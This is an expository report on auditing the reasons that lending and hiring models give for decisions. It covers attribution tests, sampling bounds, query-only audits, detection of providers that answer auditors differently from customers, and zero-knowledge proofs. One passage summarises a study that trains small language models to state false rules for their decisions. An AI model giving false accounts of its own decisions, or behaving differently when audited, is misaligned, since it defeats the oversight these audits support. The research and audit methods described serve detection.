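A notice can be lawful even if it omits a factor that could reverse the decision. An applicant who missed the pass mark by two points could reverse the refusal by improving almost anything, and a notice has room for only a few reasons. So the auditor should compare the omitted factor with the weakest reason on the notice. If the omitted factor moves the score further under the same kind of change, the lender needs to justify leaving it out. In the example, H moves the score as far as U does and the notice had room for it, so the lender has no good defence.

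Software can condense such tests into a single number. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a score called Faithfulness Estimate, which measures how well the attributions match the changes in the prediction when inputs are changed, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score is convenient for comparing explanation methods but less useful for checking notices, because the average can be good even if a minority of applicants received false reasons.

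### Applicants who could not exist

The main objection to these tests, as with marginal SHAP, is that changing one input can create an impossible applicant. Molnar and colleagues point out that this can happen even when inputs are unrelated. If most balances are small and a few are enormous, evenly spaced test values will mostly fall between them, where there are no real customers.

How much unrealistic inputs matter depends on the auditor's question. Molnar and colleagues accept that they can be the right choice for studying how sensitive a model is to an input outside the range of its data. If changing an input changes the model's output, that is evidence that the model uses the input, even when the altered file is unrealistic. But the size of the change is weak evidence of how far the input moved a real applicant's score. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* notes that an adversary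 can fool both LIME and SHAP by exploiting the unrealistic files these methods submit to the model, and an auditor's altered files could have the same weakness.

One remedy is to change related inputs together, as a counterfactual search can. Another is to keep altered values between the lowest and highest found in real files, as Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) did in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They also tested the notice without altering any inputs, by finding another real applicant who matched on the factors it listed and checking whether the model would refuse that person too.

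This neighbour test works well on the example lender. If the notice lists only high balances, the refused applicant's neighbours are everyone else with flag U. Among 400 applicants, the lender approved the 100 neighbours with U alone and refused the 99 with both flags. About half of the neighbours got their loan, so high balances cannot be the whole reason. If the notice lists both flags, the neighbours are only the 99 with both flags, all of whom the lender refused.

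The neighbour test can also pass a false explanation. Suppose a model uses only U, and everyone in the population with a short history also has high balances. A notice that gives the short history as the reason would pass, because every neighbour also has high balances and the lender refused them all. To show that the model doesn't use credit history, the auditor has to change H in the file and see that the decision stays the same, which means testing an applicant who does not exist. An auditor therefore needs both kinds of test.

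### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research centre, and the Stanford economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess carried out the most detailed public test of explanation tools for consumer lending. Blattner and Spiess also worked on the analysis of regulators who see only a summary of a lender's model. Seven technology companies that sell explanation tools took part, and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and the investment fund Flourish paid for the study.

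The data came from one of the three national credit bureaus and covered about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The researchers used roughly half to train the models and half to test them. The models predicted whether a person would have serious trouble on any credit card within two years, such as a charge-off or a bankruptcy. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs and reached AUCs of 0.820 and 0.802. Boosted trees and a larger neural network used all 652 inputs and reached 0.871 and 0.860.

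The researchers then picked 3,000 applicants whose risk was above 10% according to the boosted trees, and used each tool to identify the four inputs that did most to cause each refusal. Five of the nine tools came from companies, and the researchers set up the other four from open-source software. Six tools used SHAP. Four of these listed the inputs that raised the risk most, and the other two listed the inputs with the largest contributions in either direction. The remaining three tools used LIME.

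The researchers scored the tools with the neighbour test and a version of step 2. For the version of step 2, they moved each named numerical input by one standard deviation in the applicant's favour, switched yes-or-no inputs and gave categories a different value at random. As a benchmark, they did the same to four randomly chosen inputs. With a good tool, few neighbours should be approved, and many applicants should be approved after the changes.

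| Source of the four inputs | Complex models: neighbours approved | Complex models: approved after changes | Logistic regression: neighbours approved | Logistic regression: approved after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, upward contributions only | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME was hardly better than picking inputs at random. Changing the inputs it named raised the predicted risk by about 1 percentage point on average, whereas changing those from the better SHAP tools lowered it by about 4. LIME did far better on the logistic regression, probably because a method that fits a straight-line formula suits a model that is nearly one already. (The switched yes-or-no inputs sometimes moved against the applicant, which may have made some tools look worse than they were. A second version of the test,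 with favourable changes only, gave similar results.)

For the two tools that ranked SHAP contributions by size regardless of direction, 15% to 24% of neighbours were approved on the complex models. This is probably because these tools can list a factor that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. For example, if a clean mortgage record lowered an applicant's predicted risk more than any other factor raised it, a tool that ignores the sign would list that record. One setting in otherwise identical software can therefore determine whether a notice is true, so the auditor needs the settings in step 1.

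The better SHAP tools also passed a harder test. For each named input, the researchers instead changed the input most closely correlated with it. The named input always had the larger effect, which suggests that these tools can identify the right input among similar ones. With LIME, the named input had the larger effect only a little over half the time on the complex models.

On the complex models, changing the inputs named by even the best tool got only 15% of applicants approved. Blattner and colleagues say this is probably because four inputs out of hundreds can have only a limited effect on a prediction, and because many of the applicants were far above the cutoff. They also argue that an input's full effect appears only when correlated inputs change with it. An auditor should therefore not fail a notice just because changing the named factors leaves the applicant refused. A fairer test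 is whether changing them moves the score further than changing random or closely related inputs does.

The tools often gave different explanations for the same person. On the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Some of the differences were only in detail, so one tool might select the change in all outstanding balances and another the change in store card balances. When the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 kinds of information, the overlap between the better SHAP tools rose to 2.25.

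In a separate task, companies had to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the boosted trees, one tool succeeded for 98% of applicants, but it proposed 235 changes per person. For about a third of applicants, on average, the suggested changes involved none of the inputs given as reasons for their refusal.

Nobody knew the true reasons for these refusals, so the study could rank the tools but not measure how often any of them was right. The bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so they could not test how well lenders turn inputs into the phrases applicants read. A lender cannot cite these results as proof that its own notices are accurate, but an auditor could reasonably expect it to run the same tests.

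### Rerunning the explanation

In step 4 the auditor should change one thing at a time. The first test keeps the lender's reference group and changes only the random seed, so any change in the order of reasons is noise. The auditor can then draw different people for the reference group by the same rule, and only after that try a different rule, such as comparing applicants with everyone instead of with those who narrowly passed.

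Different comparisons can give different correct answers, so a new first reason at this last stage is not an error. But the lender should have chosen its rule for selecting the comparison in advance and applied it to everyone. If it cannot show that it did, it could have picked whichever comparison produced the reason it was most comfortable giving.

Using more altered inputs takes more computing but reduces the noise. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared rankings based on various numbers of altered inputs with a ranking based on 1,024. For LIME, the correlation with the 1,024-input ranking was 0.62 for the fewest altered inputs and only 0.79 for the largest number below 1,024. The test covered just ten cases, but it suggests that it is sensible for auditors to keep raising the number until the order of the reasons stops changing.

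A change matters more if it affects which reasons appear on the notice. If two reasons swap first and second place in 8 of 20 reruns but both stay on the notice, the applicant loses very little. A reason that drops off the notice in 8 of 20 reruns is a real problem, because chance determines whether the applicant hears about it. Stable reasons can also be wrong, since software that gave "low income" as the reason to every applicant would pass this step.

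### How many notices to check

Suppose the auditor tests 300 randomly chosen notices and finds no failures. If 1% of all the lender's notices were faulty, the chance of such a clean sample would be

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049,$$

or just under 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, a clean sample of $n$ notices puts the rate below $3/n$, so getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one of the 300 fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

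Even with a failure rate below 1%, a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year could send up to 1,000 faulty notices, and these may not be spread evenly across applicants. If people with very little credit history make up 2% of refusals, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if all six pass, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in that group. An auditor who suspects a problem with particular applicants should draw a separate sample of them.

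The calculation also assumes that the test catches every faulty notice. If the auditor skips step 3, all 300 notices could omit a principal reason and the auditor would still find no faults.

### Testing the method on planted reasons

Real loan decisions come with no known correct explanation to compare against. Researchers therefore build a model that they know relies on a particular input, then check whether the explanation method identifies that input.

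In an influential early test, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a false clue to one category of picture. The clue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the clue to other pictures, and counted a network as relying on it if the network's prediction switched to the clue's category for more than 85% of them.

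The attribution methods could find a visible tag if the user already suspected it. They did worse with the blur, and they sometimes flagged clues that a network did not use. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. For participants who had not been warned about possible false clues, no type of explanation made the problem easier to notice.

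A lender's auditor is in a better position than those participants because a credit model has a list of named inputs and the auditor can change every one of them, whereas nobody can list everything in a photograph that a network might have used. The result is still a good argument for step 3, because reading explanations and waiting for something to look odd is a poor way to find a reason the auditor doesn't already suspect.

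Later tests made the right answer more certain. A model trained on artificial data may not have learned the rule that generated the data, since many models can fit equally well. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid this by setting the parameters of small neural networks by hand. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour. In one, an input cancels the effect of another. A second responds only when several conditions are all true, like the example lender's model. A third treats zero as a meaningful value, which can cause errors in methods that use zero to represent an absent input. Lee and colleagues compare these tests to the small checks that programmers run on each part of a program. While running the tests, they found a discrepancy in how a popular explanation library had implemented a method.

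An auditor can do the same with the lender's software by building a model that takes all sixty of the lender's inputs but applies the example lender's rule, which uses only U and H. The auditor then runs the software with the lender's usual settings to explain the model's refusals. A notice is false if it names any other input, or if it leaves out U or H when the reference point has neither flag. The auditor has to write down the expected answer before running the test, including how to treat ties. For instance, *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) assigned true importances of 3, 3, 1 and 0 to the four inputs in some of its artificial datasets, so a method that ranked either of the top two far above the other would score lower.

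Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, set a stricter standard by testing whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other decisions. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, each following a hidden decision tree that used one to four of them. Some models learned to state their true rule, others learned to state a false rule based on entirely different fields, and a third set learned no explanation. A separate AI system saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool for inspecting the model's internals, and had to predict the rest.

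When the models stated their true rule, asking them worked at least as well as using any of the tools. When they gave a false reason or none, attributions based on how sensitive the output was to each field improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several more elaborate tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues deliberately chose simple rules and regard the results as a lower bound on how hard real audits are.

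The study's comparison group is worth copying. All participants saw the same ten decisions, but only some had the extra tool, so the comparison measured what the tool added. Without that control, an auditor might credit an explanation with revealing something that the ten decisions alone would have revealed.

Software that passes a planted test may still explain the lender's real model incorrectly, because several hundred trees can combine inputs in ways no small test includes. A failure is much more informative, because software that cannot recover a rule with two flags should not be used to write notices about a model with 652 inputs.

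### Scrambling the model

Explanation software could ignore the model and list the four facts on which an applicant differs most from the average approved customer. The reasons would look sensible and stay the same on every rerun. They might pass step 2 fairly often, because unusual facts tend to affect a credit score. But they would fail step 6, because they would not change when the auditor replaced the model's learned parameters with random numbers.

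According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, an explanation that stays the same after the model is scrambled is probably generic and carries no information about how the model decides. The auditor scrambles a neural network by randomising its connection weights, and could scramble boosted trees by shuffling the values at the trees' end points. Sarpong and Commey describe a companion test that also works for trees, in which the auditor shuffles the record of who defaulted, retrains the model and checks whether the explanations change.

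Some published methods fail the test. Sarpong and Commey name two older image techniques, guided backpropagation and deconvolution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and found that explanations from another method, SplitLRP, barely changed, with similarity scores of about 0.99 and 1.00.

The result can depend on how the auditor measures similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of explanation for medical images still scored 0.963 after scrambling on a common similarity measure, where 1 means the same pattern. But the tenth of the image marked most important overlapped with the original's by only 11%, about what chance would produce. For credit notices, the obvious comparison is between the lists of reasons. If a model has sixty inputs and a notice names four, two unrelated lists will share about 0.27 reasons on average, so an overlap of three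 after scrambling would be alarming.

That benchmark is slightly too strict, because an applicant's extreme card balances may make a large contribution under almost any model. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather models, shows how to allow for this. It scrambled a model with five different random seeds and measured how similar the scrambled models' explanations were to one another. The trained model's explanations were less similar to the scrambled models' explanations than those were to one another, which is strong evidence that the trained model's explanations depended on what it had learned.

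In a very small model, scrambling may not change the list of reasons, so the auditor has to check each reason's contribution. If scrambling the example lender's model moved the 25% prediction to people with neither flag, SHAP would still list both U and H for the applicant who has both, but each contribution, measured against a clean file, would change from +10 points to −10.

Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. They catch software that ignores the model, but not software that uses the model and explains it incorrectly, such as the SHAP tools that disregarded the direction of a contribution.

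### Do models that look fair use the same reasons for everyone?

An auditor may also want to know whether a model judges different groups by the same criteria. Popoola and Sheppard argue in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2025) that a lender could approve men and women at equal rates while judging men mainly on credit score and women mainly on employment history. The usual fairness statistics would not reveal this difference.

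An auditor can match each applicant with a real person of another race or sex who had the same recorded outcome and the most similar finances. This avoids simply switching the applicant's race or sex, which might produce a combination of traits that few real people have. The auditor then calculates attributions for both people from the same reference point and measures how far the two patterns differ. A large difference between two people who got the same decision counts as hidden bias.

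By this measure, hidden bias affected about 68% of people in the German loan data under an ordinary neural network and about 90% under three models adjusted to give fairer outcomes. In US mortgage data from 2024, it affected about half of people under every existing method tested. When Popoola and Sheppard trained a model to keep the attributions of matched people similar, the shares fell to 17% in the German data and 1% in the mortgage data.

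The measure probably exaggerates the problem. On artificial data where repayment depended only on finances, which did not differ between the groups, it still flagged 39% of people when applied to an ordinary network. That network predicted almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.992, so it can hardly have relied much on anything related to group. A more likely cause is that matched people are not identical. In Popoola and Sheppard's example, one applicant earns $60,000 and a match earns $62,000. Measured from a baseline of $50,000, their incomes contribute in a ratio of 10 to 12, even though the model treats both people alike. With twenty inputs, such differences can add up to a different pattern of contributions.

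The ordinary network's AUC on the mortgage data was 0.998, which is so high that the data may have included something the lender recorded only after its decision. This is another reason to treat the mortgage results with caution.

Popoola and Sheppard go too far when they equate their category of hidden bias with the different treatment that US lending law forbids. An auditor could still use their method to find cases worth examining, but should also match people within each group and measure how much their explanations differ. If the explanations differ as much when men are matched with other men as when men are matched with women, the measure provides no evidence that the model applies different criteria to the sexes.

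## What can an auditor learn from queries alone?

Most people who doubt the reasons a lender gives for a decision cannot run its model or read its logs. A consumer group may have only the letters its members received. A university team may have query access, which lets it submit invented applications and see the results. How much either group can learn depends on whether it can choose which applications to test and whether the lender gives auditors the same answers as customers.

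### Pooling letters

Suppose the example lender writes to a refused applicant, "We refuse people with high card balances." This is a claim about everyone with high balances, so a consumer group can apply the neighbour test by checking other applicants' results instead of querying the model. A single approval disproves the claim. Half of this lender's applicants with high balances got their loan, so if the group picks ten applicants with high balances at random, the chance that the lender refused all ten is about 1 in 1,000.

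The group has to hear from people who got the loan. If it collects only refusal letters, it will never find a contradiction, because the lender refused everyone who wrote in.

Many letters also make no claim that a pool could test. A US notice that lists "card balances; length of credit history" gives the reasons for one refusal and implies nothing definite about other applicants. An auditor could still compare people who received identical notices. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, measure whether people with the same explanation also get the same prediction, and show that the sample an auditor needs grows with the number of different explanations. A lender that names four of sixty inputs can send 487,635 different notices, so few people's notices may match. If it names four of 14 broad kinds of information, it can send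 only 1,001. (The auditor would also need the predicted risks, because everyone who gets a refusal notice got the same decision.)

### How many people a pool needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how large such a pool must be. Their auditor receives a random sample of people, with the model's decision and the explanation for each, and cannot ask anything else. An explanation for applicant $x$ has two parts: a region $R_x$ of similar cases, and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model $f$ within the region. For LIME, the rule is a linear formula. For an anchor, it is a single answer, such as "refuse". The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

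$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

In the letter about high card balances, the explanation's region contains half of all applicants and its error is 50%. If the lender had written "high balances and a short history", the region would contain a quarter of applicants and the error would be zero. The auditor picks a limit $\gamma$, say 10%, and tries to estimate how many of the lender's explanations have an error of at least $\gamma$.

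The difficulty of auditing depends mainly on locality, written $\lambda$, the smallest share of the population that any applicant's region contains. To check an applicant's letter, the auditor needs other people from that applicant's region. If a region contains one applicant in a million, a pool of several thousand will probably include no one from it.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditor that splits its sample in two and uses the second half to check the explanations in the first. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs at most about

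$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

people, where $\varepsilon_2$ is the error it will tolerate in its estimate and $\varepsilon_1$ is the slack it allows in the limit $\gamma$. They also prove that a pool can be too small for any method. If the number of people $n$ satisfies

$$n\le\frac{1}{2592\,\lambda^{1-8\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the larger of the two tolerances, then for every auditor there is some model and some set of explanations that will make its estimate wrong at least a third of the time. The proof assumes that both tolerances are below 1/48, that $\gamma$ is below 1/3, that $\lambda$ is below $\varepsilon_2^2$, and that the data include continuous measurements.

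When a model has many inputs, the region each explanation covers is small. If half of all applicants resemble you on each of twenty unrelated inputs, only about one in a million resembles you on all twenty. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a more extreme case where people's data lie on three concentric spheres and the model gives those on the middle sphere a different answer. Because a flat boundary can follow a curved one only over a tiny patch, a linear explanation for anyone on the outer sphere either has an error of at least one-sixth or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

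With 20 inputs, as in the German loan data, that patch contains about one person in 1.2 billion. If both tolerances are 1%, the second formula gives about 84,000 people. (This uses the region size for spheres, although the lower bound is for anchors.) A pool of 84,000 forms about 3.6 billion pairs, so about three pairs would share a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that an auditor with so few observations per region cannot learn which of several possible models the lender is using. With 30 inputs, the second formula gives about 2 billion people, more than live in the EU and the United States combined. Even these numbers may be far too low, since the first formula gives about a million billion for 20 inputs and a limit of 10%.

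### What the bounds leave open

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users are never in a position to audit explanations. This seems too strong for short rules about tables of data. They accept that anchors, which are rules of this kind, can be auditable when the table has few inputs. But a rule that mentions two inputs covers everyone who matches on those two, however many inputs the model has. Suppose "card use above 80% and a history under two years" fits 5% of applicants. To estimate how often the lender refuses such people to within 5 percentage points, an auditor needs about 740 people who fit the rule, by a standard bound, or a random pool of about 15,000 applicants. A large consumer organisation could collect that many.

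Their lower bound also describes the worst case for an auditor estimating the share of bad explanations. To prove a single letter false, an auditor needs only one contradiction if the letter's rule allows no exceptions. But a lender can make contradictions rare by adding conditions until each rule covers almost nobody. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), which applies to anchors, supports the finding that very small regions require very large samples.

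The theorem does not cover SHAP, because a list of SHAP contributions does not come with a region or a rule. This is not reassuring, because a pool of letters with SHAP explanations therefore contains no claims about other people for an auditor to check.

The theorem also does not cover an auditor who can choose its queries. In the card-use example, such an auditor could create and submit 740 realistic files that fit the rule instead of waiting for 15,000 people to send in their letters.

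### Explanations as a shortcut

If the lender answers honestly, explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor testing whether a model is sensitive to one input, such as sex or postcode. The model is sensitive if changing that input alone would change the decision for somebody. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of files that differ only in that input. If 1% of possible pairs get different decisions, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one that does.

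One counterfactual explanation is enough to show which inputs a linear model uses. Suppose a lender awards 3 points for each year of credit history, 4 points for each year in the current job and nothing for postcode, and an applicant misses the pass mark by 25 points. The nearest passing file, by straight-line distance, has three more years of history and four more years in the job. The change in each input is always proportional to its points per unit, so an input that stays the same has no weight in any decision, and the auditor can rule out postcode after a single query. The auditor can also use the same answer to reconstruct the rest of the rule, which lenders will want to keep secret.

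The shortcut fails for the example lender, whose model is not linear. The nearest approved file for its refused applicant removes only one flag, say U (high card balances). An auditor who relied on the linear result would wrongly conclude that H (short credit history) doesn't matter. Real counterfactual letters also tend to list as few changes as possible, so they may omit an input because changing it was unnecessary.

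For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues use the path that an applicant's file takes through the tree as the explanation. The auditor changes one value on the path to explore a new branch, and repeats this until a path includes the input in question. They tested the method on trees that predict credit card default, looking for the use of sex:

| Depth of tree | Number of nodes | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
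|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| 12 | 629 | 36 | 276 |
| 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These are single trees. A lender with several hundred boosted trees would have to reveal several hundred paths for each query, which it is unlikely to do.

Anchors help less reliably. In the worst case, the auditor learns no more from them than from the decisions alone, because every file an anchor covers may be further from the cutoff than the applicant's own. With typical anchors, the auditor needed fewer than half as many queries as with decisions alone to learn a linear model of income to the same accuracy.

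All of these savings depend on honest explanations. An auditor can submit a counterfactual's altered file and easily see whether the model approves it, but checking that no closer file would pass is much harder. Anchors are also hard to check, because measuring how often one holds, to within 1 percentage point, takes about 18,400 queries, compared with 300 pairs for random testing. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who suspects dishonest explanations to ignore them and test the decisions directly.

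### Certifying where an explanation holds

An auditor with query access can also measure how far an explanation extends. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest box around an applicant's file in which the explanation still matches the model. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a minimum score for how closely the explanation's formula must match the model's output, such as 0.75 out of 1.
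2. Draw a box around the file and query the model at many points inside it.
3. If every point meets the minimum, try a larger box. If one fails, try a smaller box.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, report the largest box that passed.

The guarantee is that if a share $p$ of the box fails, $Q$ random queries will all miss the failure with probability at most $e^{-Qp}$. With 1,000 queries, the auditor will miss a failure that fills 0.5% of the box less than 1% of the time, but could miss one that fills 0.01% about 90% of the time. Dhurandhar and colleagues also developed versions that concentrate queries near the worst points found so far, which helps when there are thousands of inputs.

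One test of the method used boosted trees trained on FICO's home equity loan data, which has 23 inputs. LIME's explanations usually held over a wider region than SHAP's, while SHAP's usually matched the model exactly for the applicant being explained. For one applicant, LIME's explanation scored below 0.75 even on the applicant's own file, so it had no valid region.

A certified region would improve many explanations, because the applicant would know which changes to their file the explanation still covers. But the region may contain mostly applicants who could not exist, or no real ones apart from the person who asked. Certification also measures how well a formula predicts the model's output, not whether the reasons in the letter are the principal ones.

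Some common summaries of a model's predictions can hide a problem even when the auditor can submit unlimited queries. One is the partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies. *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) simulates a hiring process in which a candidate's chance of an interview rises with age for one gender and falls with age for the other. If the two trends are equally steep and the groups are the same size, a plot of age alone will be flat. Plotting each gender separately reveals both trends, but an auditor would do this only if it suspected an interaction. If gender is not an input, the auditor also needs outside data to discover that another input is a proxy for it.

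### What each level of access can prove

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, which allows only queries, from white-box access to a model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and internal test results (*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*). They point out that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot guarantee there are none, unless the auditor assumes something about the model. The table applies their distinctions to a lender's explanations and adds a row for letters.

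| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Letters only | The lender broke its own stated rule in this case | Most of the letters are accurate |
| Queries | With a longer credit history, this applicant would have passed | Income never affects any decision |
| Model internals | Income never affects any decision, because no tree splits on it | This is the model that refused the applicant in February |
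| Training data and logs, with the model | The logged model refused the applicant, and the default records support its estimate | The logs are complete and genuine |

An auditor with access to the model can also prove facts about counterfactuals instead of only sampling them. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) computes counterfactual explanations with formal certificates for boosted trees and neural networks. The computation can be slow, and a direct search for the closest counterfactual hit its five-minute limit in 428 cases. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a quicker method that finds counterfactuals even in networks with hundreds of thousands of internal values.

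Casper and colleagues' examples come mostly from image and language models, so their argument is weaker for a lender whose model has sixty named inputs. It still applies to rare combinations of inputs and to anything the lender decided before training the model.

Lenders will object that deeper access exposes their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors test the model on the company's own servers without copying it, or work on site under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. Courts face a similar problem when they examine disputed trade secrets in private.

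*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the system that customers face. Casper and colleagues' view that auditors often need more than query access is compatible with treating it as the minimum.

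### Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

A company that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators ran in its public library of advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements that turned up. As a result, the regulators saw fewer scam advertisements than users did.

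Very little cheating may be enough. Suppose an auditor submits 400 files, half from men and half from women, and the gap between their approval rates is 1 percentage point above the permitted limit. The lender can pass by changing two answers. To catch this, the auditor can include some files for which it already knows what the lender told a real customer. If it includes $k$ of these among $n$ files, the lender changes $m$ answers, and the lender can't tell which files are the known ones, the chance of detection is

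$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k}.$$

With 50 known files and two changed answers, this is only 22%. If the lender had to change 40 answers, it would be over 99%.

Godinot and colleagues therefore try to force a dishonest company to change more answers. The company must commit to answers for a much larger set of files. The auditor then uses an encrypted lookup to retrieve the answers it wants without revealing which they are. Since the company doesn't know which answers the auditor will check, it has to falsify many more to be confident of passing. The method requires little from the auditor and no change to the model. It tests approval rates, but an auditor could use known files to check reasons too.

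Pooled letters are useful here. If a consumer group has 300 customers' letters and the data behind them, the auditor can submit the same data and compare the decisions and reasons with those in the letters. If all 300 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the two systems differ for fewer than about 1% of customers like these. The group must keep its list secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that a company that knows the auditor's reference data can always manipulate the audit, provided some model both fits the data and meets the audit's requirement.

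### Cryptographic proofs of explanations

Cryptography can tie each letter to one fixed model without revealing the model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, do this for LIME with two tools. A commitment is a short string that fixes the model's parameters but does not disclose them. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation was correct without showing them its secret inputs. In their system, ExpProof:

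1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model and fixes the settings of its explanation software.
2. An applicant submits their data and a random number.
3. The lender combines that number with a secret one it committed to earlier, and uses the result to generate LIME's altered copies of the file. Neither side can therefore steer the sampling.
4. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that the committed model scored every copy and that the linear formula fits those scores almost as well as possible.
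5. The applicant's software checks the proof.

This prevents the lender from using a harsh model for decisions and a harmless one for explanations, switching models for certain applicants, or rerunning LIME until it produces a convenient reason.

The proof took up to about 1.5 minutes to generate on a server with 64 processors, 0.12 seconds to check and 13 kilobytes to store. At that speed, a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year would need one such server for about 104 days. That seems manageable, but the models were tiny: neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and forests of five or six trees. Each proof also covered 300 runs of the model, so a lender with several hundred trees would probably need much more computing time. A variant that first searches for the nearest file with the opposite decision took nearly five minutes per proof.

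A valid proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly, but the reasons LIME gave can still be wrong. LIME did badly on the complex models in the FinRegLab and Stanford study, and a proof would not have improved its explanations.

Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a lender could train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent explanations, and then commit to that model. Detecting this requires evidence about how the lender trained it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a company commits to both its training data and its model, and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then request any calculation on the hidden data or model and receive the result with a proof. In principle, a supervisor could use this to test how changing the factors named in a notice affects the score, without obtaining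 the model. The researchers demonstrated ZkAudit on image classifiers and simple recommender systems. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proofs of training are still at the prototype stage.

Later work has extended the methods more to related problems than to reasons for decisions. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves Shapley values that measure how much each training record contributed to a model, which would not give an applicant the principal reasons for a decision. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) covers certificates that a hidden model has some property, such as fairness, on a given test dataset. It requires that a model that passes genuinely have the property, even if the company tries to cheat. A certificate could easily fail this standard if the company has already seen the test data, because the company could train the model to behave well on those cases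 alone.

Lenders may not need a full proof for every letter. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on request, and proofs of a random sample for systems that make decisions continuously. Lenders could instead use secure hardware that attests to which program it ran, which suits a high volume of decisions but requires everyone to trust the manufacturer. A supervisor with the legal power to inspect the model and its logs can establish most of the same facts without cryptography. Applicants have no such power, so they would benefit most from a proof they can check themselves.

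## How accurate are hiring models, and are their stated reasons true?

Lenders eventually find out whether their borrowers repaid, but employers have no outcome as clear as a default. A claim that a hiring model is 90% accurate therefore means little until the vendor explains what the model predicts. Some employers also use language models, which can read a CV and write a readable reason for every rejection, but it is hard to tell whether those reasons are true.

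### What should a hiring model predict?

An employer sees how applicants perform only if it hires them. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse, but an employer that hires one applicant in fifty never learns how the other 98% would have performed.

This can make a good selection method look poor. Psychologists usually judge a method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suppose an interview score has a validity of 0.5 across all applicants, and the employer hires the top fifth. The scores of those hired vary little because they are all high, so the correlation among the people hired is only about 0.26, assuming scores and performance follow bell curves.

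To correct for this, researchers need to know how much the scores varied among all applicants. When a study does not report that, they use typical values from other studies. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that such corrections have often been far too large, and they lower the average validity of most of the top-ranked methods by 0.10 to 0.20. If an interview's true validity is 0.35 instead of 0.5, an employer that hires the top fifth gets people whose average performance is better than that of about 69% of applicants, not 76%. Other psychologists dispute the revision, so even the standard figures for long-established methods are uncertain.

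The usual measure of performance is a manager's rating, which is partly opinion. If two managers' ratings of the same staff have a correlation of 0.5, even a perfect prediction of how well people work would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with one manager's ratings. If managers also underrate some group of workers, a model that does the same will look more accurate than one that rates them fairly.

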